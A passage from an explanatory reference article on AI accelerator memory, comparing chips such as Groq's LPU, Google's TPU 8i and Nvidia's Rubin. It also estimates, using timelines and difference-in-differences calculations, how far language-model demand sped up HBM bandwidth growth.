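| Groq 3 LPU | On-chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1.2 PFLOP/s (FP8) | 4 |
| Google TPU 8i | HBM | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 PFLOP/s (FP4) | 290 |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 35 PFLOP/s (FP4) | 460 |
| Google TPU 8t | HBM | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 PFLOP/s (FP4) | 480 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, 2025 design | GDDR7 | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | 20 PFLOP/s (FP4) | 2,500 |

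The Groq chip's memory figures come from Nvidia, and its speed is the total for a 256-chip rack divided by 256. The TPU figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the CPX figures come from The Decoder. Chips with a low break-even number suit decoding for a few users, while those with a high one suit prefill, where each memory read serves thousands of tokens.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) stores weights in static memory (SRAM), the fast kind that processors use for their caches. It has almost eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but SRAM takes up so much silicon per bit that the Rubin GPU has 576 times the LPU's capacity. Storing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 2,000 LPUs, or eight racks of 256, compared with four Rubin GPUs.

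Cerebras's wafer-sized processors each hold far more on-chip memory. The company's first system, the 2019 CS-1, had 400,000 cores and 18 GB of it, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026).

Nvidia hired Groq's team and licensed its technology. Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of Huang's March 2026 keynote explains how LPUs and GPUs divide the work. GPUs read the prompt, store the key-value caches and compute attention in each layer. LPUs compute the feed-forward part, which contains about two-thirds of a typical model's weights. This division makes sense because the weights are a fixed size, while the caches grow with every user and would quickly overflow the LPUs' memory.

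The two kinds of chip can also share work through speculative decoding. Each rack then keeps its own cache, and the racks exchange only draft tokens, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

In August 2026, Nvidia reported that an LPU rack had generated 3,400 tokens a second in a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. That was four times as fast as the nearest competitor, which ServeTheHome thinks was Cerebras. The test used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, with 100,000-token texts.

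Memory bandwidth doesn't limit the rack at that speed. Its 256 chips have a combined 40,000 TB/s, enough to read 31 GB of 8-bit weights in less than a microsecond, but the rack produced one token every 290 microseconds. A model's layers have to run one after another, and the chips have to exchange results between layers, so a single user can't benefit from all that bandwidth at once.

Nvidia also advertises up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-weight models when customers add LPUs to a Rubin rack. This is a projection, and Huang applied it to the most expensive tier of service, where tokens have to arrive fastest. GPU racks produce very little at such speeds, so even modest LPU output gives a large ratio. ServeTheHome reports that overall efficiency falls as LPUs do more of the work, and that GPUs remain the better choice when users can wait.

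Huang similarly advised customers to use only GPUs for high-volume services, and to put LPUs in about a quarter of the data center if they sell a lot of fast output, for example for coding. Investing in LPUs pays off only if users will pay much more for speed. In Huang's example, prices ranged from $3 to $150 per million tokens. Jon Peddie Research considers the economics of deployment a bigger test than the benchmark.

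LPUs have a supply advantage because they contain no HBM and Samsung makes them instead of TSMC. Nvidia said in August that the chips were in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to use them. The next version, the LP35, will add 4-bit arithmetic, which could halve the number of chips a model needs.

Another approach is to do some of the arithmetic inside the memory stack. Samsung built such a product, HBM-PIM, in 2021, but Nvidia's data-center GPUs still use HBM without this feature.

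### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Running prefill on a GPU like Rubin leaves most of its expensive memory bandwidth idle. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, to avoid this waste. The original version had a tenth of the memory bandwidth then planned for Rubin and 60 percent of the FP4 speed. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that it would cost about a quarter as much to manufacture, so each dollar spent on manufacturing would buy about 2.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic.

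The CPX would process the prompt and send the key-value cache to a Rubin GPU, which would generate the answer. For Llama 3 70B and a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the cache is 42.9 GB. Nvidia's newest network cards carry up to 200 GB/s per GPU, so the transfer would take at least 0.2 seconds. That is acceptable for a long prompt, especially if the transfer happens while the CPX is still processing later layers.

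Nvidia left the CPX out of its March 2026 keynote (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026), and company representatives told ServeTheHome and other reporters that they were focusing on LPUs. Later in the year, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Nvidia had restarted the project, with production planned for early 2027. According to 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new version has 168 GB of HBM4, nearly matches the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin, and has the same 2,300 W maximum power.

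If Kuo is right, the CPX will save much less HBM than Nvidia first intended. He says Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin GPU. The pair would have 456 GB of HBM, 21 percent less than two Rubins but 58 percent more than a Rubin with the original CPX. Kuo says the extra memory is enough for most long prompts and their caches. Nvidia may also have wanted more bandwidth, because prefill becomes less compute-bound when most of a long conversation is already in the cache.

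Google's eighth-generation TPUs come in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models, though each can do both. The 8t has six HBM stacks and the 8i has eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Each stack delivers about 1.1 TB/s on both chips, so the 8i's higher bandwidth comes from its two extra stacks. The 8i also has three times as much SRAM as the 8t, but 20 percent less FP4 speed. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat claims that the 8i offers 80 percent better performance per dollar than the previous generation.

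Google Cloud says the 8i's 384 MB of SRAM can keep "massive" key-value caches on the chip. One chip would have room for about 1,200 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache. The claim is more plausible for a full group of 1,152 chips, which has 442 GB of SRAM.

Vahdat promised general availability by the end of 2026, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the 8i as "coming soon". The page also announces an 8i Max with twice the HBM bandwidth.

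Specialized chips are riskier than general ones because designers have to predict what models will need. Vahdat says Google anticipated several years ago that demand for running models would grow. Tselepi and colleagues argue that hardware cycles of two to three years are too slow for how quickly models change, although they studied image generators. The CPX switched to a different type of memory before the first one shipped.

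### Adding up bandwidth across a rack

Companies can also divide a model among many accelerators, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. The 72 Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack have a combined memory bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s, enough to read the example model's 100 GB in 0.07 milliseconds. In theory, one user could get 14,000 tokens a second, but delays between chips keep the real speed far lower. By Erdil's formula, using more than about a dozen chips would not have helped a model of this size.

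Large mixture-of-experts models with many users gain more. If 16 requests on a single GPU each choose 8 of 128 experts at random, the GPU must read about 64 percent of the experts, and each read serves fewer than two requests on average. If 64 such GPUs pool their requests, each can hold two experts and apply them to requests from the whole group, so each expert handles an average of 64 requests per read.

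Measured gains from linking GPUs are much larger than the gains in bandwidth per chip. Huang said in March that Nvidia had promised 35 times as much output per watt from its Blackwell rack as from the H200, and that SemiAnalysis had since measured 50 times as much. A B200 has only 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth. FP4 arithmetic and better software also contributed, and the ratio depends on the speed per user chosen for the comparison.

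Nvidia makes a similar claim for Rubin, advertising about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell rack, at a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Both racks have 72 GPUs, so extra links can't explain the difference. Memory can explain little of it, because the B200 has 8 GB/s of bandwidth per watt of its power limit and Rubin has 8.3 to 10.7, a gain of at most a third. Most of the advertised gain must come from faster FP4, larger batches, better software or a favorable choice of test conditions.

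Bigger groups are hard to build because copper cables work only over short distances. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack connects 144 GPUs with a large circuit board, the midplane, instead of cables. SemiAnalysis attributes the rack's reported delay to the difficulty of making that board, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). Google already plans larger groups of slower chips, with 1,152 TPU 8i chips linked together, according to StorageReview. Such a group would have about seven times the NVL72's total bandwidth.

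### Do the savings reduce demand for faster memory?

If a model reads a quarter as many bytes per token, the same memory can support four times as many tokens, which should make faster HBM less urgent. But cheaper tokens may also encourage people to use more of them, which economists call a rebound effect. *What Do LLMs Want from Hardware* (2025), an opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, argues that the falling cost per query is driving demand for more hardware.

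The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. If bytes per token fall by a factor of *s*, the price falls by the same factor, and use rises by *s* to the power *e*, total bandwidth demand changes by:

s^(e − 1)

The exponent *e* is the price elasticity of demand. With a fourfold saving, an elasticity of 0.5 would double use and halve the total bandwidth needed, while an elasticity of 1.5 would raise use eightfold and double the bandwidth. The real response would be weaker because memory is only part of the cost of a token.

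Revenue figures are consistent with high elasticity but don't prove it. According to the same article, OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled to more than $10 billion in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $5 billion. If prices per token were falling, use must have grown faster than prices fell. But the models were also improving and reaching more people, so use would have grown even at constant prices.

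Higher use also doesn't always require faster memory, since companies can get more total bandwidth by buying more chips. Bandwidth per chip matters most when users want quick answers, or when power and packaging limit how many chips a company can install. Both conditions now apply to much of the industry, so the rebound argument is stronger than it would be if chips were plentiful.

Recent designs also suggest that the savings haven't reduced the demand for faster HBM. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia, trying to catch up with AMD, asked memory makers to exceed the HBM4 standard's pin speed. Grouped-query attention was already standard in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models by then. Google gave its inference chip more bandwidth than its training chip and plans to double it. These companies might have wanted even more bandwidth without the savings, so the designs can't show how large the rebound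 was.

Longer texts could use up the savings even if the number of queries stopped growing. Huang expects inputs to grow from about 100,000 tokens to perhaps millions. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache would take up 70 GB per user, more than Llama 3 70B's much less compressed cache takes up at 131,072 tokens.

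## Which advances were under way before the demand from language models?

Nearly all the main features of today's accelerators are older than the spending surge that followed ChatGPT. By March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Nvidia had sold or announced GPUs with stacked memory, matrix units, and 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Its Blackwell design was probably well under way. Rubin is the first generation that the surge could have shaped from an early stage.

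### Three ways to remove language models

The counterfactual is a world without demand from language models. This can mean at least three things, each of which excludes different purchases.

| Counterfactual | Purchases it removes | Buyers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| No surge | The extra spending since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | All the earlier buyers, including laboratories training language models on a smaller scale |
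| No language models | The surge, and the GPUs that laboratories bought for earlier models such as GPT-3 (2020) | Companies using AI for images, speech and recommendations, plus gamers, supercomputing centers and cryptocurrency miners |
| No deep learning | All purchases for neural networks with many layers, which took off after 2012 | Gamers, supercomputing centers and miners |

The "no surge" case is the easiest to study because the surge has a clear starting date. Nvidia's quarterly GPU unit sales hardly grew during 2022, so the change that followed stands out.

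"No language models" is closer to what most people mean by the question, but it is unclear whether that also excludes neural networks for translation and speech recognition. Companies already used such networks, and Google's researchers first tested the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, on translation.

### Dating by decision

Companies make most of the decisions about a chip long before they launch it. In 2016, Huang wrote in *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution* that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in Pascal, the design used in the P100, and that several thousand engineers had worked on it for three years. Nvidia announced the P100 that April, so the work probably began in 2013. Orders in 2015 could do little to change the P100's design, though they could still affect how many Nvidia made.

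Companies have to commit to a chip's features years before it ships, so demand that appeared after the commitment cannot have caused those features. If a new design takes three or four years, one that Nvidia started after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could not have reached customers before late 2025.

Designers settle the layout of the processor and its memory connections early, but the height of the memory stacks and the pin speed can change late, as with the H200's newer memory and Rubin's changing pin speed. Prices and production volumes can respond to demand fastest.

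This timeline labels a step "before" if it was public before November 2022, "during" if its development probably began before then and continued afterward, and "after" if the main decision came after November 2022.

| Date | Step | Relation to the surge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | First HBM standard | Before |
| June 2015 | First graphics card with HBM, from AMD | Before |
| April 2016 | P100, with HBM2 and fast FP16 | Before |
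| May 2017 | V100, with Tensor Cores | Before |
| 2020 | A100, with structured sparsity | Before |
| November 2021 | AMD's MI250X, with two dies and eight HBM stacks | Before |
| January 2022 | HBM3 standard | Before |
| March 2022 | H100, with HBM3 and FP8 | Before |
| November 2023 | H200, with HBM3e | Processor before, choice of memory possibly after |
| March 2024 | Blackwell, with two dies and FP4 | During, but mostly designed before |
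| 2025 | HBM4 standard, with twice as many connections | During |
| 2025–2026 | Nvidia's higher bandwidth targets for Rubin | After |
| 2026 | Rubin | During, with development starting in 2022 or 2023 |
| 2028 (planned) | Feynman | After |

The HBM4 entry is partly a guess. The first HBM standard took about three years to write, and if HBM4 took as long, work on it began around 2022.

On a logarithmic scale, the generations up to the H100 account for 73 percent of the gain in dense FP16 speed between the P100 and Rubin, but only 47 percent of the gain in memory bandwidth. Including the B200 raises these shares to 89 and 73 percent, which leaves 11 and 27 percent for Rubin. The surge in demand from language models could therefore explain more of the progress in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, although FP16 understates Rubin's gain in arithmetic.

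### HBM began as graphics memory

HBM has the longest history of any item in the timeline. *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* (Macri, 2015) dates AMD's first prototypes to 2007 and describes eight and a half years of work with partners. AMD had expected GDDR5, the graphics memory of the time, to become inefficient as it got faster, leaving less power for the GPU. AMD and SK Hynix together defined the first complete HBM specification and built a prototype.

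A committee at JEDEC, the industry's standards body, had also been working on stacked memory since June 2008, according to JEDEC's *3D-ICs* page. *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (O'Connor, 2014) dates the start of work on HBM itself to 2010.

In 2014, O'Connor, a researcher at Nvidia, described HBM as memory for future GPUs and supercomputers. It would use 6 to 7 picojoules per bit, compared with 18 to 22 for GDDR5, or about 50 watts instead of 160 at 1 TB/s. The best GPU at the time had a bandwidth of 336 GB/s, and O'Connor sketched a future one with four HBM stacks and between 512 GB/s and 1 TB/s. Both the P100 and the V100 later fell within that range. Nvidia's engineers could therefore foresee the bandwidth of those two generations at a time when hardly anyone outside research used neural networks to generate text.

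High-bandwidth memory was first sold to gamers. The Radeon R9 Fury X went on sale on June 24, 2015, and AMD (2015) promoted the new cards for high-resolution games and virtual reality. The card ran FP64 at a sixteenth of its FP32 speed, which made it a poor choice for most scientific work. Its memory delivered 512 GB/s, 60 percent more than AMD's previous top card. By AMD's measurements, the new memory delivered 42.7 GB/s per watt, up from 10.7, so at full use it would draw about 12 watts, compared with about 30 for the previous card's memory.

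Nvidia's P100 had 732 GB/s of memory bandwidth, up from 288 GB/s in the company's two preceding data-center GPUs, the K40 and M40. Nvidia explained in *Inside Pascal* (2016) that many programs were limited by memory bandwidth, especially in supercomputing, while some deep learning programs were limited more by memory capacity. Supercomputing was apparently the stronger reason for faster memory then.

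JEDEC's announcements roughly show how the market for HBM changed. JEDEC (2018) listed graphics, supercomputing, servers, networking and client devices as uses for HBM. When JEDEC published HBM3 in January 2022, it named graphics, supercomputing and servers, although SK Hynix mentioned AI in the same announcement. By 2025, JEDEC's headline for HBM4 put AI first. These lists lag behind sales, since AI companies had already been buying GPUs with HBM for years by 2018.

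The HBM3 standard also allowed for Rubin's memory capacity before the surge, although it did not require manufacturers to build stacks that large. It permitted stacks of 12 dies with up to 4 GB per die, and Rubin's 288 GB comes from eight stacks of twelve 3 GB dies. But eight stacks at HBM3's top speed would deliver only 6.6 TB/s, about a third of Rubin's bandwidth.

### Matrix units came from deep learning

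Nvidia began adapting its GPUs to deep learning after 2012, according to The Next Platform. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards, won a major image recognition contest. An early result of Nvidia's work was fast 16-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP16) in its Pascal generation of GPUs.

Tensor Cores followed in 2017. Dally has said that Nvidia chose to speed up matrix multiplication because it is the inner loop of most deep learning programs. His examples were recurrent networks, convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, which all predate the transformer. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, a month after Nvidia announced the V100. Tensor Cores would therefore exist without language models, but probably not without deep learning.

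The V100's gains mainly benefited AI buyers. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists it at 12 times the P100's speed for training neural networks, 1.5 times its FP64 speed and 1.2 times its bandwidth. Nvidia still wanted to sell one chip to both AI and supercomputing buyers. Jonah Alben, who ran its GPU engineering, told AIwire (2017) that the V100 could run games very well but that its focus was AI and supercomputing.

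The H100 is the first of these GPUs with a feature aimed specifically at language models. Its Transformer Engine switches between FP8 and 16-bit numbers in each layer of a transformer, and Nvidia (2022) claimed it would help the H100 run large language models up to 30 times as fast as the A100. Tselepi and colleagues see this generation as a shift from supporting neural networks in general to supporting transformers.

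Nvidia designed the H100 for more than language models. It tripled the A100's FP64 speed and added instructions for comparing DNA sequences and planning routes. The tests it published at launch included climate models, particle physics, image recognition and recommendation systems as well as GPT-3. insideHPC's *At GTC NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022) reported that Nvidia named both recommendation systems and large language models as uses for the chip in its launch announcement.

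Nvidia's own breakdown helps to separate the transformer-specific part. It attributed the H100's sixfold gain in peak speed to four changes:

- 22 percent more groups of cores
- matrix units that do twice as much work per tick
- a clock about 1.3 times as fast
- FP8, which doubles the speed again

Without FP8, the gain would have been about 3.2-fold. Nvidia would have had less reason to add FP8 if language models had not existed, although other neural networks can use it too. The H100 would have been the same chip without the surge in demand.

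### What the earlier buyers paid for

Gamers paid for much of the early research. In a 2026 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang said that a company's market size determines how much research and development it can do. His main example was CUDA, the software and circuitry that let programmers use a GPU for general computing. Nvidia put it in all its gaming cards, which Huang said raised their production cost by 50 percent when the gross margin was 35 percent. On a card that sold for $100, the cost would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving almost no profit. Gamers wouldn't pay extra for CUDA, but their purchases kept the company going while scientists learned to use it. Huang was recalling events from almost twenty years earlier, so the figures are probably approximate.

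Supercomputing centers bought accelerators for their precision and reliability. The P100 had 25 times the M40's double-precision (FP64) speed, and its memory could correct errors without losing capacity. The US Department of Energy also committed early, choosing Volta for its Summit supercomputer in 2014, two and a half years before Nvidia announced the Volta-based V100. Nvidia's *Deep Learning AI In the Enterprise* presents Summit as a step toward exascale computing, meaning a billion billion operations a second.

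The department also paid for research. In 2017 it awarded $258 million in exascale contracts to six companies, including Nvidia and AMD, and required them to contribute money of their own. Electronic Design's *Nvidia's Latest Chip Aims Five Thousand Cores at Deep Learning* puts the cost of developing Volta at around $3 billion. The contracts for all six companies came to less than a tenth of that, which was enough to influence features but not to replace a commercial market.

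One government supercomputer brought a large gain in bandwidth before demand from language models surged. AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, had 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth in 2021, nearly as much as the H100. It had two compute dies and eight memory stacks, the same arrangement Nvidia adopted in Blackwell, although software treated the MI250X's dies as two separate GPUs. This is good evidence that supercomputing alone could justify high bandwidth, at least for a few large customers.

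Internet companies wanted cheap, fast arithmetic on numbers stored in few bits. According to Huang, Baidu, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were early adopters of deep learning on GPUs. In September 2016 Nvidia launched two cards for running trained models, the P4 and P40. *NVIDIA Bolsters Deep Learning Portfolio with New Pascal GPUs* (Feldman, 2016) lists their uses as image recognition, speech recognition, translation and recommendations. The computing these systems needed was already growing quickly, and Baidu's second speech recognition system needed ten times as much as its first.

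Nvidia had also begun to make different products for deep learning and supercomputing customers. The P100 it announced in April 2016 had NVLink, a fast link between GPUs. Feldman (2016) reported in *NVIDIA Unveils Pascal GPU for HPC Servers* that the version launched for supercomputing that June did not have NVLink, because deep learning programs gained more from it.

### What the mining booms changed

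Cryptocurrency mining is a test case for how GPU makers respond to a sudden surge in demand. Miners, who earn coins by doing large numbers of calculations, were buying graphics cards before HBM reached the market. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon R9 Fury X 4 GB Review*, an earlier AMD design had made cryptocurrency enthusiasts a lot of money.

The speed of mining Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency people mined on GPUs, depended mostly on memory bandwidth, so miners wanted much the same thing from a GPU as a company generating text does. They bought many GPUs in 2017 and early 2018, and again from late 2020 until Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022.

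During the second mining boom, gaming cards sold for far more than their list prices. In February 2021 Nvidia announced a limit on the mining speed of a new gaming card, along with a separate line of mining cards based on GPUs it had already designed. These measures changed how Nvidia sold its chips but required no new architecture or memory.

The next generation of gaming cards didn't bring much more bandwidth either. Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 five days after Ethereum mining ended, so its engineers had been developing the card throughout the boom. The 4090 has 1,008 GB/s of bandwidth, 8 percent more than the RTX 3090 of 2020. If miners had influenced the design much, the effect should have appeared in the bandwidth.

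Nvidia had good reasons not to design for miners. Ethereum's developers had long planned to end mining, and miners could flood the market with used cards when they quit. Nvidia was already clearing unused inventory after several difficult quarters when Stratechery interviewed its chief executive in 2022 (*An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*). Falling demand from miners probably contributed to the surplus. ChatGPT appeared 11 weeks after Ethereum mining ended.

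The mining booms suggest that a surge in demand changes prices and sales tactics well before it changes designs. They are weaker evidence about a lasting surge, because each boom ended within about two years, which is less time than it takes to develop a GPU. Demand for language models has now grown for four years, and customers have committed to purchases years ahead, so Nvidia has had the time and the incentive to design for it.

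### What the dates can't settle

A company can build for customers it expects but doesn't yet have, so an early start rules out later purchases as the cause of an advance, but not the expectation of them. Work on Pascal began about a year after AlexNet, when sales for deep learning were still small. Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had been preparing Nvidia and its partners for the Groq announcement for two and a half years. Nvidia could also influence memory standards ahead of demand, because one of its employees chaired JEDEC's HBM subcommittee when HBM3 came out.

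How much this matters depends on the counterfactual. If language models had existed without the surge in demand, Nvidia's expectations and designs up to November 2022 would have been the same. If language models had never existed, Nvidia would have had no reason to expect them, and some features of the H100 and Blackwell might have arrived later or not at all.

Dates also can't show how fast the later steps would have come. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that customers outside AI don't want to pay for more expensive chips, and that AI has delayed a reckoning over rising manufacturing costs. The article is an opinion piece about AI in general and offers little data on this point, but the history of HBM in gaming cards fits the argument. Gamers bought the first HBM cards, but AMD and Nvidia now use GDDR in their gaming cards because it is cheaper. Without language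 models, HBM4 might still have appeared in 2025, or several years later, or only in a few government supercomputers.

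## Do trends across periods and chip types show an effect of language-model demand?

Trends across periods and chip types are weak evidence that language-model demand sped up memory bandwidth growth. Bandwidth in Nvidia's top data-center GPUs has grown much faster since 2022 than before. Its growth has also sped up more than in Nvidia's gaming cards, which have mostly different buyers. Language-model demand could explain this pattern, and a simple calculation puts the extra growth at about 18 percentage points a year. But the same calculation gives an effect twice as large in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

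### Three designs

Trend extension is the simplest design. A researcher measures growth before an event, extends that trend past the event, and counts anything above the trend as the effect. This assumes that the growth rate would otherwise have stayed the same, so a new memory standard that happened to arrive around the time of the event would look like an effect of demand.

Another study design compares chips that AI companies want with chips they don't, over the same years. Anything that changes both kinds of chip, such as a better manufacturing process, cancels out. But the two kinds may have been improving at different rates long before language models mattered.

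Difference-in-differences combines the two designs:

effect = (AI chips' growth after − before) − (comparison chips' growth after − before)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally. The result measures the effect only if both groups' growth would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a version of what economists call the parallel-trends assumption.

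Synthetic control applies the same idea to a mix of several comparison products, such as gaming cards, laptop memory and phone memory, weighted so that the mix tracks the AI chips before the event. The weights usually can't be negative, so the mix can't grow faster than its fastest-growing product. Data-center bandwidth grew 29 percent a year before 2022, so the method would need at least one comparison product that grew as fast, and Nvidia's top gaming cards grew more slowly.

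### Extending the earlier trend

Bandwidth rose from 0.732 TB/s on the P100 of 2016 to 3.35 TB/s on the H100 of 2022. With the same annual percentage growth, it would have reached 9.2 TB/s in 2026. Rubin has 19.2 TB/s, about 2.1 times as much. At the old rate, bandwidth would have taken almost three more years to reach that level.

The prediction depends heavily on which chip the trend starts with. The P100 was Nvidia's first data-center GPU with HBM, so a trend that starts there leaves out the jump from graphics memory to HBM. Starting a year earlier, with the M40 (288 GB/s), raises the earlier growth rate to 42 percent a year and the prediction for 2026 to 13.6 TB/s. Rubin is then only about 40 percent above the trend.

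The choice of last chip also matters. In 2024, the B200 was 44 percent above the trend line from the P100, but the B300 was only 9 percent above it in 2025 because Nvidia didn't raise bandwidth that year.

The B200 fits poorly with the theory that the surge in demand caused the acceleration. Nvidia had probably done most of the design work before ChatGPT, yet bandwidth grew about 55 percent a year from the H100 to the B200, the same rate as from the H100 to Rubin. The B200's two-die layout, which engineers had to settle early, made room for eight memory stacks instead of five. At the H100's pin speed, eight stacks would have delivered 5.4 TB/s, close to the 2024 trend value of 5.6 TB/s. Faster pins, which Nvidia could choose later, account for the rest of the B200's 8 TB/s. The surge may therefore have affected the memory speed, but probably not the number of stacks.

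Extending the earlier trend gives an implausible estimate of how language-model demand affected computing speed. Dense FP16 speed grew 90 percent a year from the P100 to the H100 and 42 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin. At the earlier rate, Rubin would have reached 12.8 PFLOP/s instead of 4. Growth more likely slowed because the earlier period included the introduction of matrix units, which Nvidia could do only once, than because language models held back the arithmetic they depend on.

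Price data show faster improvement in recent years, but the figures come from two Epoch AI studies that measured different things. The first analyzed 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of about 33 percent a year. The second found that performance per dollar grew 45 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The first study weighted every model equally and used full-precision arithmetic, while the second weighted chips by spending and included gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Growth in the second study was also very uneven, so the result depends on where the data stop.

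### Arithmetic and memory that AI buyers want less

In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPU features that AI companies value improved faster than features they need less. Across all 102 GPUs, FP16 speed grew 62.3 percent a year. FP64 speed, which scientific simulations need, grew 40.1 percent a year on GPUs with many FP64 units and 20.1 percent on those with few. Memory bandwidth grew 26.8 percent a year on GPUs with HBM and about 14 percentage points less on those with GDDR graphics memory.

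Neither gap is an estimate of what language models did, because both opened too early. The ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed in Nvidia's top GPUs shows this for arithmetic:

| GPU | Year | Dense FP16 speed | FP64 speed | FP16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 TFLOP/s | 5.3 TFLOP/s | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 TFLOP/s | 7.8 TFLOP/s | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 TFLOP/s | 19.5 TFLOP/s | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s | 15 |
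| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 37 TFLOP/s | 61 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | about 1.25 TFLOP/s | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 33 TFLOP/s | 121 |

The ratio quadrupled in 2017, when Nvidia introduced matrix units for deep learning, then hardly changed for three generations before rising sharply again after 2022. This second rise is much more consistent with an effect of language models than the long-run growth rates are, and difference-in-differences also gives a positive result. Yearly growth fell by 48 points for FP16 and 69 points for FP64 between 2016–2022 and 2022–2026, a difference of 21 points in favor of FP16.

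But the result is positive only because FP64 did even worse than FP16. Nvidia can widen the gap by removing FP64 units, as it did with the B300, even if FP16 gains little. A comparison group is supposed to show what would have happened without the extra demand, and FP64 can't do that if Nvidia cut it back to meet that demand.

Demand for AI doesn't force a company to make this choice. AMD was also selling to AI companies, yet its best GPU of 2025 had about 63 times the B300's FP64 speed and 12 percent more FP16 speed, according to the vendor comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia may also be making separate products for AI and science instead of abandoning scientific users. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* that the company has announced a version of Rubin for scientific simulation, due by 2028. If that chip has fast FP64, the gap will narrow again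 even if demand from language models doesn't fall.

The 14-point gap between HBM and GDDR is a difference between periods as well as memory types, because the HBM series begins in 2016 and the GDDR series in 2007. HBM also had a large advantage from the start, years before the surge.

When Del Sozzo and colleagues divide bandwidth by price, the trends for HBM and GDDR almost coincide, because GPUs with HBM cost more. Dividing by power similarly narrows HBM's lead. HBM gave buyers more bandwidth in one GPU, but they spent more money and used more electricity to get it. Demand could therefore have mattered, since someone had to be willing to pay, but we can't tell from these trends who that was.

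Del Sozzo and colleagues nevertheless name AI's need for computing as the main driver of GPU progress. They point out that the computing requirements of AI models have been doubling every six to ten months. Their regressions include only the year and no measure of demand, so they can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that grew over the same period. The claim is plausible, but it is also about AI in general, including the deep learning of the 2010s, rather than language models specifically.

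An earlier comparison by Epoch AI suggests that such gaps can easily arise from chance or from which GPUs are included. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for all GPUs. The range for the machine-learning group was 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI also suggested that laboratories had been buying better GPUs over time, which would make the group's trend steeper even if no chip improved any faster.

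### A worked estimate

The following estimate is original to this reference and compares Nvidia's top data-center GPU with its top gaming card. Nvidia designs both, so changes in its engineering should affect both, but they have different memory and mostly different buyers.

The gaming figures follow from the same bandwidth formula as for HBM, without the number of stacks.

| Gaming card | Year | Connections | Pin speed | Bandwidth |
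|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X (Pascal) | 2016 | 384 | 10 Gb/s | 480 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 384 | 21 Gb/s | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 512 | 28 Gb/s | 1,792 GB/s |

The growth rates follow from the first and last chip of each period:

| | Growth per year to 2022 | Growth per year after 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPUs (P100, H100, Rubin) | 29% | 55% | 26 points |
| Gaming cards | 13% | 21% | 8 points |
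| Difference | | | 18 points |

If language models caused the whole difference, data-center bandwidth would have grown 37 percent a year without them (29 + 8). Nvidia's top GPU would have about 12 TB/s in 2026 instead of 19.2.

That figure depends on the assumption that the two groups would have sped up by the same number of percentage points. The data make it just as reasonable to assume that they would have sped up in proportion. Gaming cards' growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by 55 percent. The same proportional rise would have taken data-center growth to 48 percent a year, with only 7 percentage points then attributable to language models. At that rate, a 2026 GPU would have 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

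### How far the estimate moves

Each growth rate comes from just two chips, so replacing one chip can change the answer a lot. The table shows the effect of one change at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Estimated effect, points per year |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| GTX 1080 (320 GB/s) as the gaming card of 2016 | 26 |
| Start in 2015, with the M40 and the GTX 980 Ti (336 GB/s) | 9 |
| End the data-center series with the B200 in 2024 | 18 |
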